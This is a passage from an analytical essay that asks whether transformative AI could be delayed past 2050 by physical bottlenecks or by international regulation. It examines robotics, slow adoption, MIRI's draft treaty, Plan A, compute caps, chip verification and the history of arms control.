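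Robots need to see, and the evidence on AI's vision is mixed. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), models scored between 4.6% and 27.5% on counting. But in *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgement, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2% of questions about the relative positions of objects, compared with 87.2% for people, who answered a different subset of the questions. Models seem to be bad at particular visual tasks rather than at vision in general.

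Robots need more than good vision, and physical practice is slow. A program can play millions of games of chess against itself overnight, but a self-driving car has to gather experience on real roads, where safety limits how quickly testing can expand. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is why self-driving cars took two decades to develop.

Manufacturing enough robots would also take time. If factories made 100,000 capable robots in 2030 and doubled production every two years, they would reach 100 million a year in 2050. If production doubled every year, they would reach that level in 2040. The AI Futures Project accepts that building robots and refitting factories presents a bigger barrier than office work does, but expects AI to help with the engineering and the bureaucracy.

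These starting figures are invented, but they show that physical work could pass the 24-year test simply because robotics started late or grew at the pace of an ordinary successful industry. But robots that can do most human jobs would be extremely profitable, so investors would have a strong reason to fund faster growth. TAI also doesn't strictly need such robots, since AI might transform science or military power without them.

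### Experiments that take real time

Some knowledge comes only from trying things and waiting. An AI that thinks faster can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will need to experiment on people and organisations to go beyond what humans already know, in areas from drug testing to economic policy, and that societies will not let such experiments expand quickly.

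Astral Codex Ten argues that new technology usually comes from many people tinkering with the previous generation, so each generation has to spread before the next can begin. This is one reason the blog gives only a 50% chance that, within ten years of AI that could do most knowledge work, some AI could produce a century's worth of technology in a year. It gives a 25% chance that this takes more than fifty years.

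AI can get around part of the problem by choosing better experiments, running more of them at once and learning more from each, and it could simulate some of them. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the length of clinical trials depends partly on rules that people can change, and ask what prevents more testing by computer.

Unlike the other obstacles, the need to run experiments in real time will certainly still exist in 2050, since no amount of intelligence makes people age faster in a trial. But it limits the speed of progress, and that limit may be well above what TAI requires. The industrial revolution came from slow trial and error by people with far worse tools. Even if each round of experiments took eight years, there would be time for three rounds by 2050, and rounds in software, chip design and many kinds of engineering take far less time. The need for real-time experiments makes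 it hard to believe in a century of progress in one year, but it is a much weaker reason to expect no transformation in 24 years.

### Slow adoption by firms

Even AI that could do every job might take decades to change the economy. Firms would have to reorganise work, settle who is liable for mistakes and persuade staff and customers. Narayanan and Kapoor made this the central argument of their original essay. They noted that organisations making important decisions about people, such as whether to grant bail, still mostly use decades-old statistical methods.

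In November 2026, now writing with Bommasani, they expected AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and took seriously the possibility that AI would automate AI research. But they expected social change to be slow, with people and organisations setting the pace. They also called AI "transformative", although the 2025 essay had compared it with electricity and the internet, which fall below the threshold for TAI. They gave no date and wanted to find and remove bottlenecks, so they were not predicting that the bottlenecks would last until 2050.

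Surveys show wide but shallow use of AI. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it daily. Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) show that a quarter of US businesses use AI, as do over 60% of computing and publishing firms. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

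The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users will set the pace, and that people often adopt AI without waiting for their employers. It cites a survey in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, while hospitals were still holding meetings about much simpler software. It also argues that the adopters who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces, none of which needs the average firm to change first.

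Today's surveys can't settle the matter for either side, because they measure how firms use AI that can't yet do most jobs. A company that gets little profit from a chatbot might still quickly adopt an AI that needs no more supervision than an employee. Such an AI could also do much of the installation work that companies adopting computers had to hire specialists to do. New firms could start with AI and take customers from old ones that refused to change.

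A long delay has precedents. By Astral Codex Ten's estimate, personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. Electricity took even longer to raise productivity. If TED-AI arrived in 2032 and spread like the personal computer, it would reach most jobs in 2052. But the transformation would probably be visible well before then, and TAI only has to be under way by 2050.

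Epoch AI's researchers have a reputation for expecting transformative AI to take decades, and in 2025 the organisation published Ege Erdil's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten calls them the smartest people he knows with late timelines. He thought their case depended mostly on slow adoption, but later added that someone at Epoch AI had denied this. In autumn 2026, Owen and Bye of Epoch AI made a more limited case. They concluded that AI is far from automating AI research, but also that progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier. Their findings are a reason to doubt that AI will take over AI research within months, but no longer much of an argument that transformative AI will take until the 2050s.

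### When the delays add up

Most of these obstacles look too short to delay transformative AI past 2050 on their own, but several could follow one another. AI might not master hard-to-check work until 2035, or control capable robots until 2040. If building those robots and reorganising firms around them then took another 12 years, transformation would come in 2052.

The total would be much smaller if the delays overlapped. Robot makers don't have to wait for TED-AI before they build factories, and firms can reorganise while AI is still improving. If all the work in this example began in 2027 and each part took as long as before, the slowest part would finish in 2039. The actual delay is probably between these two estimates, because some steps depend on earlier ones. For example, few investors will pay for a hundred million robots before a robot can do a useful job.

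In the most believable version of the hard-AI scenario, therefore, AI becomes extremely capable in the 2030s, but the effects on the economy do not show until after 2050. This requires that the delays come mostly one after another and that very capable AI do little to shorten them.

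## What a regulatory delay lasting to 2050 would require

For regulatory stabilisation to work, governments would have to restrain AI until the end of 2050 in every country able to build it. An agreement that took effect at the start of 2030 would have to last 21 years. No current law or treaty is designed to do this, so the evidence comes from detailed proposals and the history of arms control.

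An early proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would ban training AI anywhere in the world with more than an agreed amount of computation. Later proposals are much more detailed. They would stop AI development at very different points, and some would not prevent transformative AI from arriving.

### Two designs that stop further progress

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the race as a coordination problem: nobody gains from a superintelligence that goes rogue, but more capable AI brings real benefits along the way. The full draft, which the US and China would lead, comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial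 Superintelligence*. It sets these limits:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Companies may keep running the models they already have, but may not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

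The ban would cover training runs larger than about a thousandth the size of the largest runs of late 2026. Scher and colleagues set the threshold low because nobody can tell before training a model what it will be able to do, and because algorithms would improve before a treaty took effect. They would also ban research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips, but allow AI for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. The halt has no end date. Governments might lift it once researchers had spent years solving problems in making AI do what people intend, which could take decades.

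*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, includes an option called Plan S, for "shut it all down". In the version it sketches, companies may keep running existing AIs and build new data centres to serve them, but nobody may create new AIs. Plan S is worked out in much less detail than the main proposal, but in the discussion under the project's announcement, one author calls it "a serious proposal" that might be the better of the two.

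Either design could produce regulatory stabilisation if it started early enough. Daniel Kokotajlo estimates in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that if AI had stopped improving in July 2026, its effects over the next two decades would still have been comparable to the internet's. That would be a large change but not a transformative one. But if a freeze started in 2030 and companies already had AI that could do most office work, letting them keep using it might be enough to transform the economy. The later a freeze starts, the more it has to restrict the use of AI as well as its development.

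### Why Plan A doesn't count

The main proposal in *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is called Plan A. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, one of its six authors, as wanting development to take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so". The story runs as follows:

1. In the late 2020s the US and China agree to place almost all AI chips under joint supervision.
2. From the early 2030s they let companies train more capable AI, under a shared ceiling that rises at the same rate for both countries.
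3. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI that matches top human experts (TED-AI).
4. Vast numbers of these AIs work on how to make superintelligence safe, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without the deal it would have arrived in 2030.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors call this a slowdown, but it is slow only compared with an uncontrolled race. In their scenario, the economy grows by about 85% in 2032–33, and the two governments later have to cap growth at one doubling a year, which would multiply output 32-fold in five years. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have paid work, and most people live on a dividend from the AI economy.

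Under Plan A, economic growth reaches about 30% a year, the usual threshold for transformative AI (TAI), within a few years of the plan's start. The plan therefore delays superintelligence without delaying TAI past 2050, and expecting it to succeed is no reason to assign a higher probability to TAI not arriving by then.

| | MIRI's halt | Plan S | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models | None above 10²⁴ FLOP | None | Allowed under a rising ceiling |
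| Existing models | Stay in use | Stay in use | Stay in use |
| Computing power | Members may limit chip production | Can still grow | Grows quickly under audit |
| Planned end | When AI is safe to develop, perhaps after decades | Open | Superintelligence in 2040 |
| TAI by 2050? | Probably not, if it starts early | Probably not, if it starts early | Yes |

Plan A still matters here because governments could use the same machinery to enforce a lower ceiling.

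### Counting chips and checking their use

All three designs depend on knowing where the world's AI chips are. Chips are convenient to regulate because the most capable models need thousands of them and very few companies can make them. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), TSMC alone makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. The same brief warns that developers' own reports cannot replace outside checks.

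Under MIRI's draft, every member country would have 120 days to register each cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) and move it to a declared site. A cluster of that size would need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and owners would have to give two weeks' notice before moving any. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction.

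Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal what it is being used for, so inspectors would stay on site, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the results matched. They could also require slow connections between chips. Training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does, so a data centre with slow ones could still serve customers but couldn't easily train a large model.

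Plan A's inspections would work similarly. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the biggest data centres are too large to hide and that governments could use manufacturers' sales records to find most of the remaining chips. The team estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of them. Sites that train models would publish records of everything they do, while sites that serve customers would stay private. Kokotajlo puts the cost at 0.1% to 1% of the price of each new data centre.

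The monitoring equipment is not fully developed yet. Alexander expects the work to take one or two years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for controls inside the chip that could withstand a capable government, and would rely on human inspectors until then. Neither timeline would seriously hinder an agreement that starts in 2030, provided someone pays for the work soon. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, similarly concludes from the nuclear record that, with certain preparations, checking AI agreements should be no harder than problems arms inspectors have already managed.

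Research is much harder to inspect than hardware, since a better algorithm can exist in one person's head. MIRI's draft relies on the small number of people involved, which Scher and colleagues estimate at about 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies. Governments could interview them, track where they work, place auditors in the riskiest organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Large secret efforts would probably come to light, but Scher and colleagues admit that a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers might go unnoticed.

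The draft mostly controls training, because the AIs of 2025 didn't seem able to contribute much to research on their successors. Once an AI can do such research, inspectors also have to check what people use it for, which is more intrusive and may not be possible to do reliably. This problem has grown since the draft. METR's finding that AI has already sped up Anthropic's research suggests that an agreement starting in 2030 would face it from its first day.

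### Countries outside the deal, and countries that break it

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China both stopped but no one else did, the next competitor would need perhaps a couple of years. A delay to 2050 therefore has to cover nearly the whole world.

MIRI's draft uses access to chips as the main incentive to join. Members may own and buy AI chips under supervision. Outsiders would normally get neither chips nor the machines to make them, and inspectors would monitor any computing power they rented from members. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, could accept inspections without formally joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. Plan A offers other countries more: data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. A halt would leave much less wealth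 to share, so its backers would have to rely more on pressure.

When one member suspects another of cheating, MIRI's draft gives the accused country five days to explain itself. If the US and China both agree, inspectors can then demand entry to a suspicious site within 24 hours, so either country could block an inspection on its own soil. The draft partly compensates by leaving both free to use their own intelligence agencies and act on what they find. They would start with sanctions and, as a last resort, could sabotage or bomb the facility.

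Such a threat might work against a small country, but it is much less believable against a nuclear power such as the US or China, the two countries most able to build advanced AI. Plan A is meant to make retaliation less dangerous. Each country would hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres, or the two would build them in third countries. Kokotajlo gives the example of putting American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that each country could destroy the other's without attacking its homeland.

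### How a compute cap loses its effect

Suppose that governments cap training at 10²⁴ FLOP at the start of 2030 and never change the number. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continued until the end of 2050, algorithms would become

3²¹ ≈ 10¹⁰

times as efficient. A legal training run in 2050 would then achieve what would have taken 10³⁴ FLOP in 2030. The cap would have lost ten orders of magnitude of its bite, which is as much as effective compute gained by 2050 in the earlier example where nobody regulated AI at all.

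To keep the cap equally strict, governments would have to divide it by three every year. By 2050 it would fall to 10¹⁴ FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in about a tenth of a second. Problems would start much sooner, because after a little over four years a training run of 10²² FLOP, which MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, would match one that needed 10²⁴ FLOP at the beginning.

This also weakens the usual answer to fears of a surveillance state. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, another post on Astral Codex Ten, points out that an H100 costs about $40,000 and that Plan A's rules mainly cover such chips, so nobody would need a licence for a laptop. That is true only while training dangerous AI takes a data centre. If a laptop were enough, governments would have to inspect laptops or give up on the delay.

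Tightening the cap can't do the whole job, then, and research has to slow down too. The table shows how much difference the speed of algorithmic progress makes to a fixed cap:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Orders of magnitude lost in 21 years | Years until a run at the cap matches one that was 1,000 times larger at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 10.0 | 6 |
| Twofold | 6.3 | 10 |
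| 1.5-fold | 3.7 | 17 |
| 1.2-fold | 1.7 | 38 |

The largest training runs of late 2026 use roughly 1,000 times as much compute as MIRI's cap would allow. If the cap stayed fixed, algorithms could improve by no more than about 39% a year without making up for that gap before 2050.

The cap itself would slow algorithmic progress, which depends partly on growth in compute. One participant in the discussion of Plan A informally guesses that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If so, and if a cap eliminated all of that progress, the loss over 21 years would shrink from ten orders of magnitude to one. But progress can also come in large steps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years' progress at once.

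Another participant argues that researchers who can publish freely will probably find an algorithm that needs only modest hardware, and wants governments to restrict publication as they do for nuclear weapons research. One of Plan A's authors replies that this would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is. That objection matters more for a plan to develop AI safely within a decade or so than for a delay to 2050, which would probably fail if research stayed open for 21 years.

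MIRI's draft would let the head of its technical body lower the cap immediately, but only for thirty days. After that, the US and China would both have to agree to keep it lower. They might have to agree to a new reduction every year or two, each time further restricting their companies.

### The chance that an agreement lasts 21 years

If an agreement has the same annual hazard of collapse, *c*, in every year, then:

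P(it lasts 21 years) = (1 − *c*)²¹

If the agreement has a 3% chance of ending each year, it has a 53% chance of lasting until the end of 2050. If the yearly chance of ending is 5%, that falls to 34%, and at 10% it falls to 11%. To be 90% sure that the agreement would last, one would have to believe that its chance of ending was only about 0.5% a year.

The history of arms control gives a rough idea of which figure is realistic. The 1987 treaty between the US and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles lasted 32 years, until the US withdrew in 2019. The START treaty on long-range weapons took effect in 1994, and Russia and the US kept to it and its successor until a suspension in 2023. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, by Alexander's count, lasted barely two years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970. Together, these agreements had three collapses in about 119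 years of combined operation, or 2.5% a year. At that rate, an AI agreement would have a 59% chance of lasting 21 years.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty perhaps shouldn't count as a success here, because North Korea left it and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty survived because it still served its purpose with one more nuclear state, but a single country with transformative AI might well defeat the purpose of an AI agreement. Counting 2006 as a fourth collapse raises the hazard to 4% and lowers the chance to 42%. Four hand-picked treaties aren't enough to settle the hazard, but they make 3% to 5% look reasonable.

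The hazard probably wouldn't stay constant either. It might fall as inspectors gain experience and governments get used to a treaty, but it might rise as cheaper chips and better algorithms make cheating easier every year and the people who remember why the agreement seemed necessary retire. A country can also leave. MIRI's draft requires a departing country to give a year's notice and surrender or destroy all its large chip clusters, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions didn't stop North Korea.

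If the agreement collapsed in the late 2040s, transformative AI might still not arrive by 2050. If developers needed five years to build it after the collapse, the agreement would have to last only 16 years. The chance of that would rise to 61% if the annual risk of collapse were 3%, and to 44% if it were 5%.

Plan A's supporters see the danger of collapse as a reason not to attempt a long delay. Alexander lists it first among the risks of going too slowly, and expects that an agreement that did nothing for fifty years would probably fall apart and return the world to where it started. He also thinks a long delay would expose the world to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that advanced AI might help prevent. He would accept a delay of a decade or two. So the people who have worked out in most detail how a delay would work don't want one as long as regulatory stabilisation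 requires.

### Secret projects

The most obvious way to cheat is to hide chips before inspectors arrive. *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up post from the AI Futures Project, estimates that a well-run Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the US clear evidence. Before allowing for detection, the team's median estimate for a secret project was 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At half their maximum speed, that many chips could repeat a 10²⁷ FLOP training run, close to the largest of 2026, in just over two weeks. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of hidden chips, however small their share of the total.

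Kokotajlo replies that a project running on smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones. This argument works for Plan A, where the open projects keep advancing and a cheat would mostly be trying to catch up. It is much weaker for a halt, because even a slow secret project eventually takes the lead when everyone else has stopped.

Supporters of a halt can answer that a secret project would also be short of ideas, because researchers elsewhere would no longer be publishing them. Its hidden chips would age too, and the government would have to get replacements past the inspectors at the factories. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project would need more than ten years to reach the point where AI rapidly improves itself. That is long enough for a plan that ends in 2040, but it may not be for an agreement that has to last until 2050.

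*Additional research for Plan A* warns that secret projects become much more worrying if the deal starts once AI is already automating AI research. In the scenario, the deal starts a year before AI can fully automate coding. Full automation of AI research is a later milestone. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for it was the end of 2028, and in November he and his colleagues moved their forecasts to 2027. By their forecasts, the time to start the deal is about now.

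Governments might also have less reason to cheat than they did with nuclear weapons, because an AI that escaped control would threaten its owner first. China is behind, which gives it another reason to comply with a deal that Alexander describes as an enforced tie. Neither reason would deter a government that believed it could control its AI, and such a government would be the most tempted to build one.

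### What follows a collapse

An agreement that fails can also speed up the race that follows. Tom Davidson, a critic of Plan A, calls the data centres that companies would build during the slowdown "dry tinder", because companies could quickly switch them from permitted work to developing better AI if the deal failed. Kokotajlo accepts the danger and says that developers might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as they would have had without a deal.

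His answer is the kill switches, which would destroy everything that countries had built since the agreement began. If they worked, they would return the world to roughly where it was before the agreement, which in Plan A's story is only a year or two from superintelligence. So even a perfect reversal in 2045 would probably leave enough time for transformative AI to arrive by 2050.

Regulators seeking a delay to 2050 would do better to prevent a build-up of chips. For this reason, MIRI's draft agreement lets the US and China limit how many chips the world makes each year. Scher and colleagues also considered dismantling existing chips and factories, after which a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because the world would lose the use of the AI it already has.

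A milder variant would tightly restrict the supply of computing power and let research on algorithms continue more slowly. One participant in the discussion of Plan A thinks this would give a delay of 15 to 30 years in many cases, and *Additional research for Plan A* says it would be easier to enforce. If the restrictions collapsed, there would be less hardware for a race, but a secret project could use every algorithm researchers discovered in the meantime.

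## How likely governments are to agree on such a delay

Governments have held back several technologies for decades, but none as valuable as TAI would be. No AI policy in force in December 2026 comes close to imposing a long delay, so the chance of one depends mostly on what could change governments' minds.

### Technologies that countries have held back

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three technologies that people passed up despite strong incentives: nuclear power, geoengineering (such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet) and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The table lists the first two alongside three international agreements. Most of the dates for nuclear power and geoengineering come from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

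| What countries held back | For how long | How well it has held | What they gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Treaty in force since 1975 | No known large-scale use, but the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme into the early 1990s | A weapon that is hard to aim and that nuclear powers hardly needed |
| Nuclear test explosions | Partial ban since 1963; full ban signed in 1996 but never in force | From 1999 to 2024, only North Korea tested | Some improvements to weapons that the main powers had already tested many times |
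| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Treaty signed in 1987 | Very well, despite some illegal production in China in the 2010s | Coolants and spray gases that soon had substitutes |
| Nuclear power | Since 1964 in the US, 1987 in Italy and 2011 in Germany | Well in some countries, not at all in others | In some countries, tens of billions of dollars a year |
| Geoengineering | Since the 1970s | Opponents have stopped most experiments | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |

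Geoengineering has by far the largest value in the table, but most of its benefit lies in the future, so the temptation is not yet at its strongest. TAI would be worth even more. If it raised growth to 30% a year, a world economy of over $100 trillion would gain more than $30 trillion in the first year. Much of that would go to whoever owned the AI, whereas everyone shares the benefits of a cooler climate. AI Impacts is unsure who could have captured the gains in its cases, and considers this the biggest reason to doubt that they show people resisting a strong temptation.

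The great powers lost little by making the two military agreements. The US gave up biological weapons in 1969, when it already had thousands of nuclear warheads. A country that gave up advanced AI would have no comparable substitute if a rival cheated.

Nuclear power is a better model of how ordinary rules might slow AI. In the US, safety regulation raised the cost of building a plant about tenfold. Utilities built fewer plants, so engineers got less practice at building them cheaply, and the usual fall in costs stopped around 1970. Regulators had little reason to loosen the rules, because people blame them for accidents but give them no credit for cheap power. Rules that kept AI out of hospitals, banks and schools could likewise deprive developers of the revenue that pays for new chips.

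But such rules apply only within a country's borders. Italy banned nuclear power while neighbouring France came to rely on it. This matters less for reactors, because the risk grows roughly in proportion to the number of plants, so each country reduces it by building fewer. A delay to TAI, however, would end for everyone if a single country built it.

### What base rate the record supports

These five cases can't give a base rate on their own, because the table includes only cases in which somebody held back. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* has the same limitation, since it collects cases in which people resisted a technology but has no matching list of cases in which they gave in. Maas, a legal scholar who studies technological restraint, has a longer list of about 160 candidate cases, but he says many of them need much more analysis.

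Some of these technologies may not have been good enough. Maas argues that the electric car, one of his examples, lost to petrol in the early twentieth century partly because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine. The poor batteries of the time explain the loss at least as well.

Maas also sees a bias in the other direction. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he argues that people remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop and forget the ones nobody built. For example, few people now remember Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. When a government abandons a project, later observers tend to assume that it could never have worked.

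Another approach is to start from inventions that changed whole economies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. Suppose there have been twenty of these and governments never acted together to delay one for decades. A common rule of thumb adds one imaginary case of each outcome to the record, which gives a 1 in 22 chance, or about 5%, that governments will delay the next one. This list is biased the opposite way, because an invention that governments had suppressed everywhere would never have changed an economy.

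Nuclear weapons programmes make a fairer sample because some countries held back and others didn't. Maas counts 31 to 38 programmes that countries undertook or considered. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so roughly three-quarters of the programmes came to nothing or ended in disarmament. Delaying TAI, though, requires every capable country to hold back. If five countries could build it and each had an independent 75% chance of abstaining, there would be only a 24% chance that all five abstained. A treaty would make their choices less independent, which should help. On the other hand, many countries went without nuclear weapons because an ally's weapons protected them.

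The record therefore supports a probability of something like 5% to 25%, and AI probably belongs near the bottom of that range. Maas notes that restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and earned no money during that time, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. In 2022 he thought these features were all weak or missing for AI. Since then, both public dislike of AI and the profits from it have grown a lot.

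### What governments and companies have done so far

A policy can delay AI by decades only if it slows growth year after year, rather than setting AI back once. For example, if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a tax that doubled the price of chips would set developers back by less than four months.

In the harshest American measure so far, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned nineteen days later, on 1 July. An executive order that June called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), a legal analysis, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

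Powers like these could delay a product by months, but they would delay TAI by less, because a company can keep training its next model and using it for research while it waits for permission to sell the current one. Still, they show that the US government can act against a leading developer within days and without a new law.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is weaker, and its commitments are voluntary. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), from Reuters, reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, will form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. An audit might delay a model for weeks or months, but the accord does not limit what companies may build.

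Congress is considering stronger measures. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. It might cause delays of months.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A strict regulator could turn that into a delay of a year or more for products, though probably less for research.
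- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. That could delay TAI by years, and by decades if every later government kept the limit tight and other countries copied it.

None of the three is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor of the House by mid-September. A new Congress convenes in January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. If it passed in the middle of 2027, they would begin around the end of 2028, by which time many forecasters now expect AI to have taken over AI research.

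American chip controls mainly delay China. Since 19 November, companies have needed a licence to put advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who said the Chinese developer Moonshot would expect a year or more between major releases, twice the present gap, if it lost this access entirely. That would delay Moonshot, which is already behind, by months or years. It wouldn't change when the leading American companies reach TAI, although a larger lead might make Washington more willing to slow them down.

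OpenAI's proposal would probably take effect too late to delay TAI. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), from The Next Web, reports that on 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, suggested that AI developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise as developers showed they had adequate safeguards. AI that was even slightly better than people at most work could transform the economy, so a limit above the human level could delay superintelligence by years without delaying TAI.

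The companies also disagree about how to measure such a limit. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), sharing his company's figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. If he is right that developers could game it, a limit based on perplexity wouldn't last for decades.

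### Talks between the US and China

Any long delay needs China's agreement, and the US and Chinese governments have at least started to talk. After a state visit in September, they set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Both governments' statements describe its purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits (quoted in ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). They also announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they will speed up work on communication in military crises.

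The two governments also plan to share good practice in testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Many basic details of the alert channel were still missing in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that nobody had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

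None of this delays TAI, but arms control began in a similar way. The US and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed on a partial test ban within two months. They took until 1972 to agree to limit the number of missiles. If agreements on AI followed that timetable, the first limits on development would come in about 2035.

### What the public wants

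Most Americans are worried about AI. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% said AI is developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. A September poll by Quinnipiac University, cited in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Quinnipiac found 91% want the US to set safety guardrails. Senator Bernie Sanders has gone much further and called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

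People who want guardrails, or even a slower pace, may also want AI to cure diseases within a decade, so these numbers are limited evidence of support for a long delay. Campaigners, too, are mostly asking for less than a halt. In September a coalition of safety and consumer groups asked Senate leaders for mandatory standards and independent audits, which it described as its minimum. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* also found regional differences, with people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and Europeans and North Americans more nervous. American opinion could support a delay of months or years, but there is little sign yet of public demand for one that lasts decades.

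### Forecasts of stricter controls

In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, held a two-day workshop on AI policy. Aldred (2023), in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop*, gives the median forecasts. About 20 professional forecasters and subject experts took part, but only five or six answered each question on average, so the figures are rough:

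| Policy | Deadline | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on computing capacity | 2027 | 15% |
| Compulsory reporting of large training runs | 2026 | 15% |
| Compulsory software on chips to track their use | 2028 | 7% |
| A US–China treaty requiring "mutual transparency over large training runs" | 2030 | 16% |

The second forecast soon looked too low. In October 2023, five months after Aldred published the results, President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs. President Trump cancelled the order in January 2025. So governments can regulate AI sooner than forecasters expect, but they can also reverse that regulation quickly.

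The treaty in the last row would let each country see what the other is training, without limiting it. The group put the chance of that treaty by 2030 at 16%, so a treaty that stopped development would have to be less likely than that.

In an informal online discussion, the forecaster Matthew Barnett gave similar odds, over 10%, to the more drastic possibility of "draconian" controls on chip production and use. These would cut the largest developers' effective compute by more than 99% compared with a world without regulation. He gave no deadline.

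Even controls this severe might not hold AI back until 2050. Developers would make up for a 99% cut in two years if effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, or in under seven years if it doubled each year. Like a compute cap, the controls would have to keep tightening to delay AI for decades.

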